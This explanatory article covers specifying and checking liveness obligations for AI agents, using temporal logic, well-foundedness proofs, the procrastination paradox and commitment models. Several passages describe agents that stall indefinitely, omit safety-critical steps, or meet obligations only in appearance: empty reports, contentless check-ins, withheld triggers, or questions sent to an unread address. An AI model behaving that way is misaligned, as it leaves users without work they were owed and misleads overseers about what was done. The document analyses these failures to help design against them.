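# Liveness obligations for AI agents: specifying, training and checking that an agent eventually acts

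## Safety properties, liveness properties and the run of an agent

A liveness obligation requires an AI agent to eventually do something, such as report back to the user, keep checking in during a long job, or finish instead of stalling. Most rules for agents instead list things that must never happen, such as deleting a user's files or sending a password to a stranger. Computer scientists have distinguished these two kinds of requirement since the 1970s, when they needed to prove things about programs that run side by side and may never stop, and most of the vocabulary for agents comes from that work.

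Omissions are common in practice. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined coding agents on SusVibes, a benchmark that tests working code for security holes. Among the GLM-5.3 runs that produced working code, 56.92% omitted at least one safety-critical action, while 30.00% contained a forbidden action. Some runs could have both faults, and the figures are estimates because another language model assigned the labels. In one run of a different model, the agent added a "Remember me" login to a backup program, passed the functional tests and stopped. It never wrote the check that rejects expired sessions, so an old cookie continued to work.

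### The agent loop and its trace

An agent of this kind is a program in which a large language model chooses the actions. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes it as having four parts: the model, a set of tools, an environment in which the tools run, and a context window, which is the text the model reads. At each step the model reads the context and proposes a tool call, such as a search or a shell command. The environment executes the call, the surrounding code appends the result to the context, and the model reads again. Under the usual stopping rule, a reply with no tool call ends the task (*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, 2026). A cap on the number of steps may also end it. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) points out that a loop with no effective cap can keep triggering model and tool calls indefinitely.

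The time-ordered record of one run is its *trace*, a term that *When to Intervene?* (2026) also uses. A full trace contains every action and observation, but stating rules only requires recording which of a few facts are true at each step.

Take a user who asks an agent to find out why a nightly backup keeps failing. At each step the agent may work, check in with a short message, report its findings, or stop. Four propositions describe this:

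- *asked*: the user makes a request at this step
- *checkin*: the agent sends a sign of life
- *report*: the agent delivers its findings
- *done*: the agent has stopped

An ordinary working step makes none of them true and appears as {}. A fifth proposition, *delete*, marks a step at which the agent deletes a file. A tidy run then looks like this:

{asked} {} {checkin} {report} {done} {done} {done} …

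The endless *done* follows a convention from Alpern and Schneider's *Defining Liveness* (1985), which repeats the final state of a terminating run forever. This makes every run an infinite sequence, so the same definitions apply whether or not the agent finishes.

An agent's *policy* is the rule that selects its next action from the task and the trace so far. Feng and colleagues write this as aₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | x, τₜ), where x is the task and τₜ is the trace after t steps. The "~" means that the action is drawn from probabilities given by the policy π, so the same history can lead to different actions. In reinforcement learning, the trainer attaches a number, the *reward*, to each step and adjusts the policy to raise the expected total. Since a run may have no end, trainers usually shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, which gives the total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … If a report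 gets a reward of 1, everything else gets 0, and γ = 0.99, then a report after 100 steps contributes about 0.37, a report after 1,000 steps about 0.00004, and a report that never comes 0. The total therefore barely differs between a very late report and one that never comes, whereas the definitions below strictly separate the two cases.

### Invariants and safety properties

Alpern and Schneider define a *property* as a set of infinite runs, the ones that count as acceptable. An agent satisfies the property if every run it can produce is in the set.

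The simplest properties are *invariants*, conditions that hold in every state of every run. "No step deletes a file" is one. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) works through an example in which one process puts messages into a buffer and another takes them out. The invariant is that the number of messages in the buffer is never below zero or above the buffer's capacity. The proof shows that this condition holds at the start and that no step of either process can break it.

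Lamport called the wider class *safety properties*, which state that something will not happen. Some concern order, such as "The agent never reports before it has checked in at least once." Nobody can test this property by looking at a single state, because {report} is fine after a check-in and wrong before one. The usual remedy is to add a variable that records the past, as *Safety and Liveness Properties*, an essay on Hillel Wayne's website, explains for programmers. With a variable *has_checked_in*, the rule becomes the invariant that *has_checked_in* is true whenever *report* is true. Lamport (2024) notes in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that extra variables can turn any safety property into an invariant.

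Alpern and Schneider's formal definition rests on the idea of a point of no return. Write σᵢ for the first i states of a run σ. Then P is a safety property if

for every run σ outside P, there is an i such that σᵢβ is outside P for every infinite continuation β.

The finite piece σᵢ is a *bad prefix*. For example, {asked} {} {delete} is a bad prefix for "never deletes a file", because nothing the agent does later can make the run satisfy that property.

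### Liveness properties

A *liveness property*, in Lamport's 1977 wording, states that something must happen. The model for it was termination, the promise that a program will finish. Few of the algorithms Lamport cared about were meant to finish, though, so a more general notion was needed, and the names "safety" and "liveness" came from the theory of Petri nets, an older way of modelling processes. Lamport gave a rigorous definition of safety in 1984. Alpern and Schneider supplied the one for liveness a year later: P is a liveness property if

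for every finite prefix α, there is an infinite continuation β such that αβ is in P.

No finite observation can refute the property "the agent eventually reports". Even after ten thousand working steps with no report, appending {report} gives an acceptable run. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) describes the contrast in terms of whether a finite prefix can falsify a property: "always for safety, never for liveness". The good thing that a liveness property requires need not be a single event. "Keeps checking in" requires infinitely many check-ins, so no single check-in satisfies it.

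The definition causes confusion when people apply it to agents, because the continuation β can be any sequence of states, including sequences that no real agent could produce. Someone who sees {asked} {done} knows that the report will never come, since a stopped agent does nothing more. Formally, though, {report} could still follow, so the prefix does not refute "eventually reports". Adding the rule "the agent does not stop before it has reported" catches this failure. That rule is a safety property, and {asked} {done} is a bad prefix for it. Feng and colleagues judged obligations at the end of each run, so their 56.92% counts failures of this kind, which are visible in a finite run. The added rule does not catch an agent that neither reports nor stops, and a list of forbidden actions need not exclude such an agent either.

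Safety and liveness properties also require different proofs. To prove a safety property, one shows that each step preserves an invariant. A liveness proof needs what Alpern and Schneider call a well-foundedness argument, which shows that some quantity keeps falling until the good thing happens and cannot fall forever. If the backup agent reads one unread log file at every step, receives no more files, and reports when none are left unread, the number of unread files is such a quantity.

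### Every property is a conjunction of the two

Many natural requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. One example is "the agent deletes nothing until it has reported, and it does report". This is not a liveness property because it has bad prefixes, namely any that contain a deletion before a report. It is not a safety property because a run in which the agent works forever without deleting or reporting violates it but has no bad prefix. The requirement combines a safety property, "no deletion before a report", with a liveness property, "a report eventually comes".

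Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the argument can be stated briefly in plain terms, starting from any property P.

1. Let S be the set of runs in which every finite prefix could still be continued to a run in P. This is a safety property, and it contains P.
2. Let L be P together with all the runs outside S.
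3. A run in both S and L must be in P, because the only other members of L lie outside S. So S and L together give back exactly P.
4. L is a liveness property. Take any finite prefix. If some continuation of it is in P, that continuation is in L. If none is, then every continuation lies outside S, and so is in L as well.

Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, proved the theorem in a different way and checked all their proofs in the proof assistant Isabelle. For someone writing rules for an agent, the theorem means that any requirement about single runs has at most two parts: what must never happen and what must eventually happen. The only property that is both a safety property and a liveness property is the one that every run satisfies.

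### Linear temporal logic

English is a poor medium for such requirements. In 1977 Amir Pnueli introduced temporal logic to computer science, and Lamport and Owicki, in *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs*, later used it for liveness proofs. The version most common in work on agents is *linear temporal logic* (LTL). It adds four operators to "and", "or", "not" and "implies", and it evaluates a formula at a position in a run:

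- X p ("next"): p holds at the next state.
- p U q ("until"): q holds now or at some later state, and p holds at every state before that.
- F p ("eventually"): p holds now or at some later state.
- G p ("always"): p holds now and at every later state.

"Next" and "until" are enough to define the other operators. F p is "true U p", and G p is "not F not p". In the tidy run above, X checkin is false at the first state and true at the second, and (not delete) U report is true from the start.

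Four formulas cover the running example. F report means that the agent eventually reports. G(asked implies F report) means that every request gets a report. GF checkin means that from every point in the run a check-in still lies ahead or is happening now, which amounts to infinitely many check-ins. G not delete means that the agent never deletes files. The first three are liveness properties and the last is an invariant. Here is how they fare on four runs:

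| Run | F report | G(asked implies F report) | GF checkin | G not delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {asked} {} {checkin} {report} {done} {done} … | true | true | false | true |
| {asked} {} {} {} … (works forever) | false | false | false | true |
| {asked} {checkin} {} {checkin} {} … (no report) | false | false | true | true |
| {asked} {report} {asked} {delete} {} {} … | true | false | false | false |

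The last run shows why F report is usually too weak. A single report satisfies it permanently, so the user's second request can go unanswered. In the first run, the agent did everything right but still fails GF checkin because it finished. Alpern and Schneider observe that liveness properties are not closed under intersection. Here, "keeps checking in forever" and "eventually stops for good" are both liveness properties, but no run satisfies both. The user probably wanted GF(checkin or done), which requires check-ins only while the agent is running.

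Formulas of this form already appear in work on language-model agents. Elkoussy and Perez use G(search implies F cite), which requires a citation to follow every search. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) defines 30 properties for systems of cooperating agents. The first, AG(request implies AF response), requires that every user prompt eventually get a response. It uses a related logic in which A means "on every possible future".

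Some authors use finite runs instead of infinite ones. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) treats a plan as a finite list of actions and uses a finite-trace version of LTL, in which F report is false if the list ends without a report. This works for a plan or a finished run. But an "eventually" rule still cannot be refuted while the run continues, so Elkoussy and Perez check such rules only after execution ends.

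### What a deadline changes

Suppose the user wants a report within three steps of asking. In LTL this is

G(asked implies (report or X report or XX report or XXX report)).

Now {asked} {} {} {} is a bad prefix, because a report at the fifth state or later comes too late. For any fixed number of steps k, a run that breaks the rule must contain a request followed by k steps with no report, and the run up to that point is a bad prefix. So an obligation with a deadline is a safety property, and a *monitor*, a program that reads the run as it happens, can detect the violation as soon as the deadline passes. "At least one check-in in every ten steps" is a safety property for the same reason.

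A safety property can still oblige an agent to act, since an agent that does nothing may break it. Safety and liveness differ in whether a violation ever becomes visible, not in whether the property forbids or requires action.

*From Liveness to Promptness* suggests that designers who write "eventually" tend to mean "within some number of steps", without knowing the number. "Reports within k steps" is a safety property for each particular k. If the specification only requires that some k exists, it is equivalent to F report, which no finite run can refute. Someone therefore has to choose k, and a hard bug may need more steps than an easy one.

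Whether a deadline is measured in agent steps or clock time also matters. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, attributes the shift towards safety to the "liveliness" of time, the fact that the clock advances whatever the program does. A count of agent steps can stop advancing. If the backup agent hangs inside its second tool call, it never reaches the third step and a three-step deadline never expires, but a ten-minute deadline still expires.

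## Why rules against bad actions allow endless delay

An agent that does nothing never deletes a file, leaks a password or sends a false report. It keeps every rule of the form "never do X", as long as X is an action. *Liveness*, Lamport's tutorial on checking algorithms, makes the same point about mutual exclusion, the rule that two processes must never use a shared resource at the same time. An algorithm in which no process ever uses the resource keeps that rule.

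Safety rules other than bans on single actions can also allow endless delay. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) defines a safety property so that, if it permits a run, it also permits that run cut off at any point with the last state repeated forever. The definition applies only to properties that do not depend on how often a state repeats. A deadline counted in steps does depend on this, so an idle agent can break "report within three steps". However many safety rules of the kind Lamport defines a designer adds, an agent that starts in a state they all permit can satisfy them by staying there.

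### A run in which every step is permitted

An idle agent is easy to notice. It is harder to notice one that always has a reason to look a little further. Suppose the backup agent has three rules: delete nothing, do not report before checking in at least once, and do not stop before reporting. Its run might go like this:

| Step | State | What the agent does | Why it does not report yet |
|---|---|---|---|
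| 0 | {asked} | receives the request | it has read nothing |
| 1 | {} | reads last night's log | the fault may be older |
| 2 | {} | reads last week's logs | a disk warning needs a second source |
| 3 | {checkin} | tells the user it is still looking | the second source is unread |
| 4 | {} | reads the disk's own log | it mentions a process with another log |
| … | {} | reads one more source | that source points to another |

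In this run, the agent follows all three rules. It deletes nothing, it cannot report too early because it never reports, and it never stops. Each reason in the last column may be a good one, but if the sources never run out, the user waits forever.

Nobody can point to the step where the run went wrong, because at every step the agent could still have gone on to report. Lamport (2000), in *Fairness and Hyperfairness*, calls a specification *machine closed* if every finite run that satisfies its safety part can be extended to one that also satisfies its liveness part. A system with such a specification can never "paint itself into a corner", and Lamport recommends machine closure for any specification of an implementation. The three rules together with "eventually reports" are already machine closed, so no single step is at fault and better drafting does not help.

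Checking that the agent can still deliver the report does not show that it ever will. *The importance of liveness properties (with TLA+ Part 2)*, a blog post on a tool for checking designs, gives the example of a system with six possible runs, four of which reach the good state. A reachability check passes as soon as it finds one of those four. Only a liveness check finds the two runs that never reach that state.

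Progress on other work can also hide endless delay. In Lamport's tutorial, the checker finds a run of one simple lock in which one process waits at the entrance forever while another repeatedly enters and leaves. An agent that keeps answering new requests could neglect an old one in the same way.

### An optimiser that always waits

An agent that maximises reward may still delay endlessly, even though an unsent report earns nothing. Suppose the report is worth 100 now, each further step of research raises its value by 12%, and the discount factor is 0.9. Waiting one step then multiplies the report's present value by 1.12 × 0.9 = 1.008, so a report sent after n steps has a present value of 100 × 1.008ⁿ.

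| Steps before the report | Value when it arrives | Present value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 311 | 108 |
| 100 | about 8.4 million | 222 |
| never | 0 | 0 |

At every step, waiting one more step to report earns 0.8% more than reporting immediately. There is therefore no best time to report, and an agent that always picks the higher-earning option never reports and earns nothing.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes a similar trap, in which a reservoir of utility doubles at every step and needs a fixed amount of upkeep. An agent with an endless horizon maintains the reservoir forever and never taps it. In general, the trap arises when expected rewards grow faster than the discount shrinks them, so the sum that defines a state's value has no finite total. Casper adds that an agent can fall into the trap without storing such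 a value function, as long as it acts as if it had one.

The example depends on narrow assumptions. At 11% growth, the factor is 0.999 and the agent reports at once. At the original growth rate, it reports at once if it estimates a 1% chance per step that the run will be cut short, since 1.008 × 0.99 is about 0.998. A report on a failed backup also doesn't become 80,000 times more valuable in 100 steps. If its value stops growing at 1,000, the agent reports at step 20, because waiting another step would add less value than discounting removes. With bounded rewards and a fixed discount factor below 1, some finite delay is always at least as good as never reporting.

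A mistaken estimate removes that protection. If the agent judges at every step that one more source will improve the report by 12%, and never notices that the last fifty sources did not improve it, it waits forever. This seems the more realistic danger, since it requires only a repeated error.

### The procrastination paradox

An agent can delay forever even if the prize does not grow. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that delays because it can prove that the job will get done. Fallenstein and Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied the theory of highly capable AI. They call this problem the *procrastination paradox* and cite a 2013 technical note by Eliezer Yudkowsky for it.

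1. The agent's only goal is that it presses a certain button at some time. It does not matter when.
2. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. Doing nothing leaves its code and its situation unchanged.
3. The agent considers doing nothing. Its successor, which is the same program one step later, will then either press the button or find a proof that a press will come later anyway.
4. The agent accepts whatever its successor can prove. In both cases, then, a press will come.
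5. Waiting is therefore as good as pressing, and the agent waits.
6. The successor is in the same position and goes through the same argument, as does every successor after it. No press ever comes.

The agent's argument for waiting is like an induction with no base case, because each version of the agent relies on the next to press the button and none of them presses it.

In the formal version, the agent has a default action, here pressing the button, and departs from it only if it finds a proof that another action is at least as good. Pressing is worth 1. Waiting is worth whatever the same program achieves at the next step. To prove that this is also at least 1, the agent needs the principle behind step 4:

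if the system T proves a statement, then the statement is true.

But the agent also reasons in T. *Löb's theorem*, a 1955 result in logic, states that if T can prove "if P is provable, then P", then T can prove P. If T contains that implication for every P, it proves every statement, including 0 = 1. Step 4 therefore makes T inconsistent, even though it looks like ordinary confidence in one's own later reasoning.

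If the agent instead uses standard set theory, which does not contain the principle, it can no longer prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button by default. But it also can no longer approve harmless changes to itself, a difficulty known as the *Löbian obstacle*. In an example from Weaver (2013), *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, a machine builds an assistant to prove theorems in the machine's own system. When the assistant reports a proof, the machine can conclude only that the statement is provable, not that it is true, so it has to check the proof line by line before it can act.

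*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes two opposite errors that agents can make in trusting their future selves. Agents that do so because they trust the output of their own reasoning are inconsistent. Agents that do so without reason tend to be consistent but put tasks off forever, "because they can do them later".

Fallenstein and Soares discuss two partial remedies. One is a sequence of systems from T₇ down to T₀, in which each system accepts only the proofs of the one below it. An agent that starts at T₇ can justify handing over to a successor only seven times. The other remedy allows an unlimited series of successors, but extends trust only to statements of the form "for every time t, some checkable fact holds up to t". Their example, that the AI has not destroyed the world by time t, is a safety property. "The agent presses the button at some time" has a different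 form, so this result does not cover it. Discounting helps by limiting how much the distant future can add, which lets them restate a comparison of total rewards in the form the result covers.

The paradox requires an agent that has unlimited steps, is indifferent to delay, faces a situation that never changes, trusts its successor completely, and is willing to wait when waiting is only as good as acting. Language-model agents rarely meet all these conditions. They often have a step limit, every step costs money, and they do not choose actions by searching for proofs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) similarly objects that AI's recent success came from statistical learning rather than logic. It adds that proofs about the world rest on assumed probabilities and are no more reliable than statistical calculations.

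Fallenstein and Soares accept part of this. In an abstract reproduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they say that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They defend the model as the best one available for *Vingean reflection*, which means reasoning reliably about a successor that is more intelligent than oneself and whose actions one cannot predict in detail. In their 2014 paper, they also argue that the informal argument requires only enough trust in the successor, and they report that a system using probabilities instead of proofs fell into the paradox in almost the same form. Later work on the trust problem includes *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), which proposes two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid Löb's obstacle, and Demski's *Understanding Trust*, which studies when expected-utility maximisers preserve their properties as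 they modify themselves.

None of this is evidence that present agents procrastinate. But even without a theorem about provability, an agent can make the same mistake of treating a later opportunity to act as a guarantee that it will act. Suppose the backup job runs over many sessions, and in each session the agent leaves a note for the next that reads "report once the logs are complete". If the agent finds the logs incomplete every time, gathers some more and passes on the same note, it never reports.

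### Proving that the report will come

The standard way to rule out endless delay is the well-foundedness argument that liveness proofs rely on. Call the falling quantity μ, and suppose that two things hold:

- μ is a whole number, zero or more, in every state.
- Every step that does not produce the report lowers μ by at least 1.

If μ starts at 12, the report comes within 13 steps, because a thirteenth step without one would push μ below zero. The count of unread log files works for a fixed set of files but fails in the endless run above, because each source the agent reads adds another to the list.

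The proof also requires the agent to keep taking steps. Lamport notes that every algorithm needs an added fairness requirement to make it do anything. The usual one, weak fairness, means roughly that a process keeps taking steps if it can. For the backup agent, this is an assumption about its surroundings, that the program around the model keeps calling it and its tools return answers. Assuming weak fairness for reporting would be circular, because reporting stays possible throughout the endless run and the assumption would already imply that the agent eventually reports.

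μ being a whole number matters because a quantity that can take fractional values can fall at every step without ever reaching zero. Suppose the agent measures its remaining uncertainty about the fault, and each step halves it. The uncertainty goes from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 and so on but never reaches zero, so an agent that waits for certainty waits forever. If the agent instead has to report once its uncertainty is below 5%, it has to report after five steps.

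Some proofs use a pair of numbers. Say the agent has three suspects, and each suspect it rules out may reveal any finite number of new log files about those that remain. Write (suspects left, files unread), and compare the first number before the second. A run might go

(3, 2) → (3, 1) → (3, 0) → (2, 40) → (2, 39) → …

The second number jumps from 0 to 40, but the pair has still fallen because there is one fewer suspect. The first number can fall only three times, and between those falls the second counts down to zero. So the agent must eventually run out of things to investigate, and if it reports at that point, it is certain to report eventually. But nobody can say in advance how many steps this will take, because the next suspect might have 40 files or 4,000.

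If an agent chooses at random and has at least a 1% chance of reporting at every step, it eventually reports with probability 1, even though no quantity has to fall. However, it is not enough for every step to have some chance of producing the report. Suppose past delays make another delay more likely, so that the chance of reporting at step n is 1/n² from step 2 onwards. The chance that the agent never reports is then exactly one half.

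### Whether deadlines make liveness unnecessary

A proof that a report will arrive eventually is of little use to someone who needs it by Monday. Lamport concedes this, and even calls it meaningless to ask whether a real system satisfies a liveness property, because answering would require observing the system forever and real systems do not run forever. He describes liveness as "always an approximation to the property we really care about". For example, people may want a program to finish within 100 years, but proving that would require distracting assumptions about timing. They instead prove that it finishes eventually, which at least shows that it contains no infinite loop.

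Replacing the liveness property with a deadline requires someone to choose the deadline, often without knowing how long the task will take. Even for ordinary software, verification has mostly left out speed targets because they are too hard to formalise, according to the course notes *Lecture 26*. A short deadline cuts off useful work, while a long one lets the agent delay. In *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith study agents that must complete a task by taking a costly action a set number of times within a fixed number of steps. They find that a rational agent tends to put off the costly actions.

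Still, a designer can decide to cap an agent at 200 steps without predicting how long the task will take, and for a single bounded task that may be enough. Liveness is more useful when the agent keeps hitting the cap and someone has to work out why. Lamport answers the complaint that "eventually" could mean a billion years by pointing out that an algorithm that never terminates will not terminate in a billion years either. Raising the cap from 200 steps to 2,000 may be worthwhile if the agent's procedure reduces some measure of the work remaining, but otherwise it may only prolong the delay.

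If the agent misses a 200-step deadline for reporting a failed backup, a monitor can flag the miss, but the user still has no explanation for the failure. The deadline requirement is then violated whatever the agent does next, so it doesn't distinguish a report at step 201 from no report at all. A requirement to report eventually does distinguish them. The two requirements have to stay separate, because "report within 200 steps and report eventually" is equivalent to the deadline alone and is also false once the deadline has been missed. Neither requirement makes the agent act. A program that only blocks forbidden actions doesn't either, so it can leave a task safe but unfinished.

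## How to write an obligation precisely

Nobody can check an agent's run against the instruction "Report back when you know something", though it is clear enough between colleagues. It doesn't specify what counts as knowing something, how long the agent may take, or whether "still looking" is a report. Engineers who verify hardware and software had the same problem long before language-model agents existed. One response was to collect the common kinds of requirement and write a formula for each.

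### From instructions to formulas

Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999) compiled such a collection in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* for people with little training in temporal logic. They show why it was needed with the rule that a lift may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call at that floor and the opening of its doors there, which takes five nested "untils" to write in LTL. Each entry combines a *pattern*, which states what must happen, with a *scope*, which states the part of the run where the pattern applies. The scope can be the whole run, the part before or after an event, the part between two events, or the part after one event until another.

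To test whether a short list of patterns was enough, the researchers gathered 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, including communication protocols, operating systems and avionics. Of these, 511 fitted a pattern. The most common was *response*, in which one event must always be followed by another, with 245 cases. The patterns for "never" and "always" had 204 cases combined. More than half of the specifications came from the researchers, their collaborators and their students, but response was also the most common pattern in the rest. Obligations are therefore common in software specifications, although nobody has done a comparable count for AI agents.

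The main patterns look like this for the backup agent. F≤k p means that p holds now or within the next k steps, and U≤k sets the same limit on "until".

| Pattern | Requirement | Formula | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The agent reports at some point | F report | F≤200 report |
| Response | Every request is followed by a report | G(asked implies F report) | G(asked implies F≤200 report) |
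| Recurrence | The agent keeps checking in until it stops | GF(checkin or done) | GF≤9(checkin or done) |
| Until | After a request, the agent carries on until it reports | G(asked implies (not done U report)) | G(asked implies (not done U≤200 report)) |

"Report back" is a response property, and "keep checking in" is a recurrence property. The deadline for check-ins is 9 because the current step counts too, so any ten steps in a row must contain a check-in or the end of the job. Some textbooks use these words differently. The lecture slides *Specification Checking* reproduce Manna and Pnueli's classification, in which GF p is called "response" and "obligation" means a safety property or an eventuality.

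The "until" row needs care because LTL also has a *weak until*, W, which does not require the awaited event to happen. "Not done W report" therefore only restates the earlier rule against stopping before reporting. The choice of scope can also determine whether a formula uses U or W. In the online catalogue's *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, the formula for "P happens between Q and R" uses W, and the one for "P happens after Q until R" uses U. A designer who wants a report "between the request and the end of the job" may pick the "between" formula, but an agent whose job never ends can satisfy it without reporting.

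"Do not stall" is harder to write because it needs an observable sign of progress. Suppose the agent starts with three suspects for the fault, and *progress* is true whenever it rules one out for good. *Progress* can then be true only three times, so GF(progress or done) requires *done* to become true eventually. If *progress* were true whenever the agent read another log, the endless run described earlier would satisfy the formula.

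Later catalogues added clock time. *A Property Specification Pattern Catalog for Real-Time System Verification with UPPAAL* (Vogel, Carwehl and colleagues, 2022) provides sentence templates in which the designer fills in the events and the time limit. One example, from a network of body sensors, requires the system to detect an emergency within 250 milliseconds of a sensor reporting high risk. The templates it builds on also allow a lower limit, so a response can be too early as well as too late.

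### Who owes what to whom

These formulas do not record who asked, who has to answer, or which report answers which request. If two users ask about two different backups and the agent then sends one report, G(asked implies F report) is still true. The catalogue's page on the *Response Property Pattern* notes that each cause need not have its own effect.

Research on multi-agent systems fills these gaps with the notion of a *commitment*. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, defines it as a relation between four things:

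C(debtor, creditor, context, discharge condition)

The debtor owes something to the creditor. The context is the group whose rules apply and which settles disputes, and the discharge condition is what fulfils the commitment. Here the debtor is the backup agent, the creditor is the user, and the context might be the company's operations team. Fornara and Colombetti (2009), in *Specifying Artificial Institutions in the Event Calculus*, similarly define a commitment as binding a debtor to a creditor, concerning either an action or a state of affairs. They use this definition to monitor whether agents fulfil their obligations.

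Singh insists that the condition be judged by the state of the world, not by what the debtor believes. Committing to make the sky green differs from committing to make it look green to the creditor. Similarly, "the backup works again" and "the user believes that the backup works again" are different conditions, and the agent's belief that it has reported does not show that either one holds.

The 1999 definition leaves out time. *Cupid* (Chopra and Singh, 2015) presents a language for writing commitments that adds triggers and deadlines. In its main example, if a customer orders and pays at least 90% of the price within ten days of a quote, the merchant must ship within five days of the payment. Every order, payment and shipment has an identifier, so a shipment discharges only the commitment it belongs to. The paper also shows that such rules are easy to get wrong. "For every price and every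 item, if the price is paid, the item is delivered" obliges the merchant to deliver every item there is after a single payment. If "every item" becomes "some item", the merchant can satisfy the rule by delivering any item. For the backup agent, we can avoid this problem by numbering the requests and writing report(r) for a report that answers request r.

An obligation also needs a way to end without being fulfilled. In Singh's scheme, the creditor or the context can *release* the debtor, and the debtor can *cancel* the commitment only under the group's rules. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* treats cancelling after the trigger as a violation. An agent that cancels a promised report at that stage because it decides by itself that the user no longer needs it has therefore broken its commitment, even if it is right.

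If the agent passes the job to a second agent, the delegation rule determines who is responsible for it. Singh's 1999 definition makes the second agent the debtor. In the later course *Service-Oriented Computing* (Singh, 2019), the original debtor remains ultimately responsible. The later rule is safer for agents because under the earlier one, two agents could keep handing the job to each other without either ever being late.

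Process modelling, which describes how organisations handle cases, offers a practical way to keep track of obligations. In a Dynamic Condition Response (DCR) graph, a *response relation* from activity A to activity B means that carrying out A makes B pending, optionally with a deadline. Another activity can exclude B, and the rules then no longer apply to it. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype chatbot built on such graphs. A language model interprets what the citizen types, and a separate rule engine records what is pending. An obligation therefore stays on record even if the language model loses track of it, though the model can still misinterpret an answer and send the case down the wrong path.

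### Obeying the formula and missing its purpose

G(asked implies F report) is true of every run in which *asked* never holds. That is the right result if nobody made a request, but the wrong one if the system missed a request. Suppose the *labelling function*, which decides whether an event has occurred, sets *asked* only when a message contains the word "report". The message "Can you find out why the backup keeps failing?" then creates no obligation, and the agent can ignore it without a violation being recorded. Chopra and Singh's language distinguishes discharged commitments from *expired* ones, whose trigger did not happen in time. A log that counts the two separately would reveal an agent that has no violations but has fulfilled no requests either.

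Designers can look for such cases before anything runs. *Formalization and Analysis of Real-Time Requirements* describes a feasibility study in which a tool checked requirements for consistency and for vacuity, the technical name for this problem. Most of the effort went into understanding the requirements.

An obligation's trigger should be something the agent cannot withhold, such as the user's message or the passing of an hour. For example, "When the investigation is complete, report" becomes G(complete implies F report). An agent that keeps finding more logs to read never completes its investigation, so it never owes a report.

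Even with a sound trigger, the agent can meet the obligation with an empty report if any message to the user counts. "The backup failed" would meet the deadline but tell the user nothing new. A stricter definition might require the report to name the cause and the log line that shows it, but then an agent that hasn't found the cause in time can only miss the deadline or invent a cause. A better definition would also accept something an honest agent can always deliver, such as a list of the causes it has ruled out. The designer could instead require the user to accept the report, but then the agent can't fulfil the obligation unless the user replies.

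Check-ins have the opposite problem, since an agent that sends one every second satisfies GF checkin. A minimum gap prevents this. For example,

G(checkin implies (X not checkin and XX not checkin))

forbids another check-in during the next two steps. The gap must be shorter than the longest silence the recurrence rule allows, or no run can satisfy both. A gap does nothing about check-ins without content, so the labelling function might count only messages that name something the agent has done since the last one.

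### A user who never answers

Suppose the agent wants to restart the storage server and asks the user for permission. The user is on holiday, and the run continues {asked} {question} {} {} … without an answer. This violates G(asked implies F report), although the agent is waiting for good reason. The traditional remedy is a *fairness assumption*, in this case that the user answers every question:

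G(question implies F answer) implies G(asked implies F report)

The formula no longer counts the user's silence as a failure by the agent, but it also no longer requires anything of an agent whose user is silent. The agent can even avoid all its obligations by sending one question to an address that nobody reads. The assumption is then false and the whole formula is true, whatever happens to the other requests. Nobody can detect this from a finite run.

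Fairness assumptions make more sense for parts of the system that the designer controls, such as the scheduler that decides which process runs next, but they don't prevent every case of endless waiting. Yaacov, Elyasaf and Weiss (2024), in *Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive*, describe a railway crossing that at least three freight trains must approach. Their checker found a run in which one freight train approaches and then only passenger trains do, forever. A fair scheduler would rule out this run. But another rule requires a maintenance train between any two freight trains, and the program sends only three maintenance trains. If all three come between the first two freight trains, the rule blocks the third freight train forever, even if the scheduler is fair.

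For the absent user, the designer can replace the assumption with a time limit on waiting:

- G(question implies F≤24h (answer or escalate))
- G(escalate implies F≤1h report)
- not restart W permission

To escalate, the agent passes its question to a named colleague of the user and stops waiting. It then has an hour to report what it knows, including the unanswered question. None of these formulas depends on anyone replying. The last one forbids the agent from treating silence as permission to restart the server.

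Public administration already works this way. Chalkidis and colleagues model the Danish rules on extra study grants for students with disabilities. A case manager who asks an applicant for more medical information must set a deadline. If the applicant doesn't reply by then, the engine no longer lets them send the information, and the agency decides based on what it has, which often means a rejection. The applicant can ask for an extension, and the case manager must then set a new deadline. The warning about not replying is on page 14 of a 21-page guideline, so an AI agent that asks a question should say in the question what will happen if no answer comes. Extensions can also postpone a decision forever, whether an agency or an agent is waiting, unless someone limits their number.

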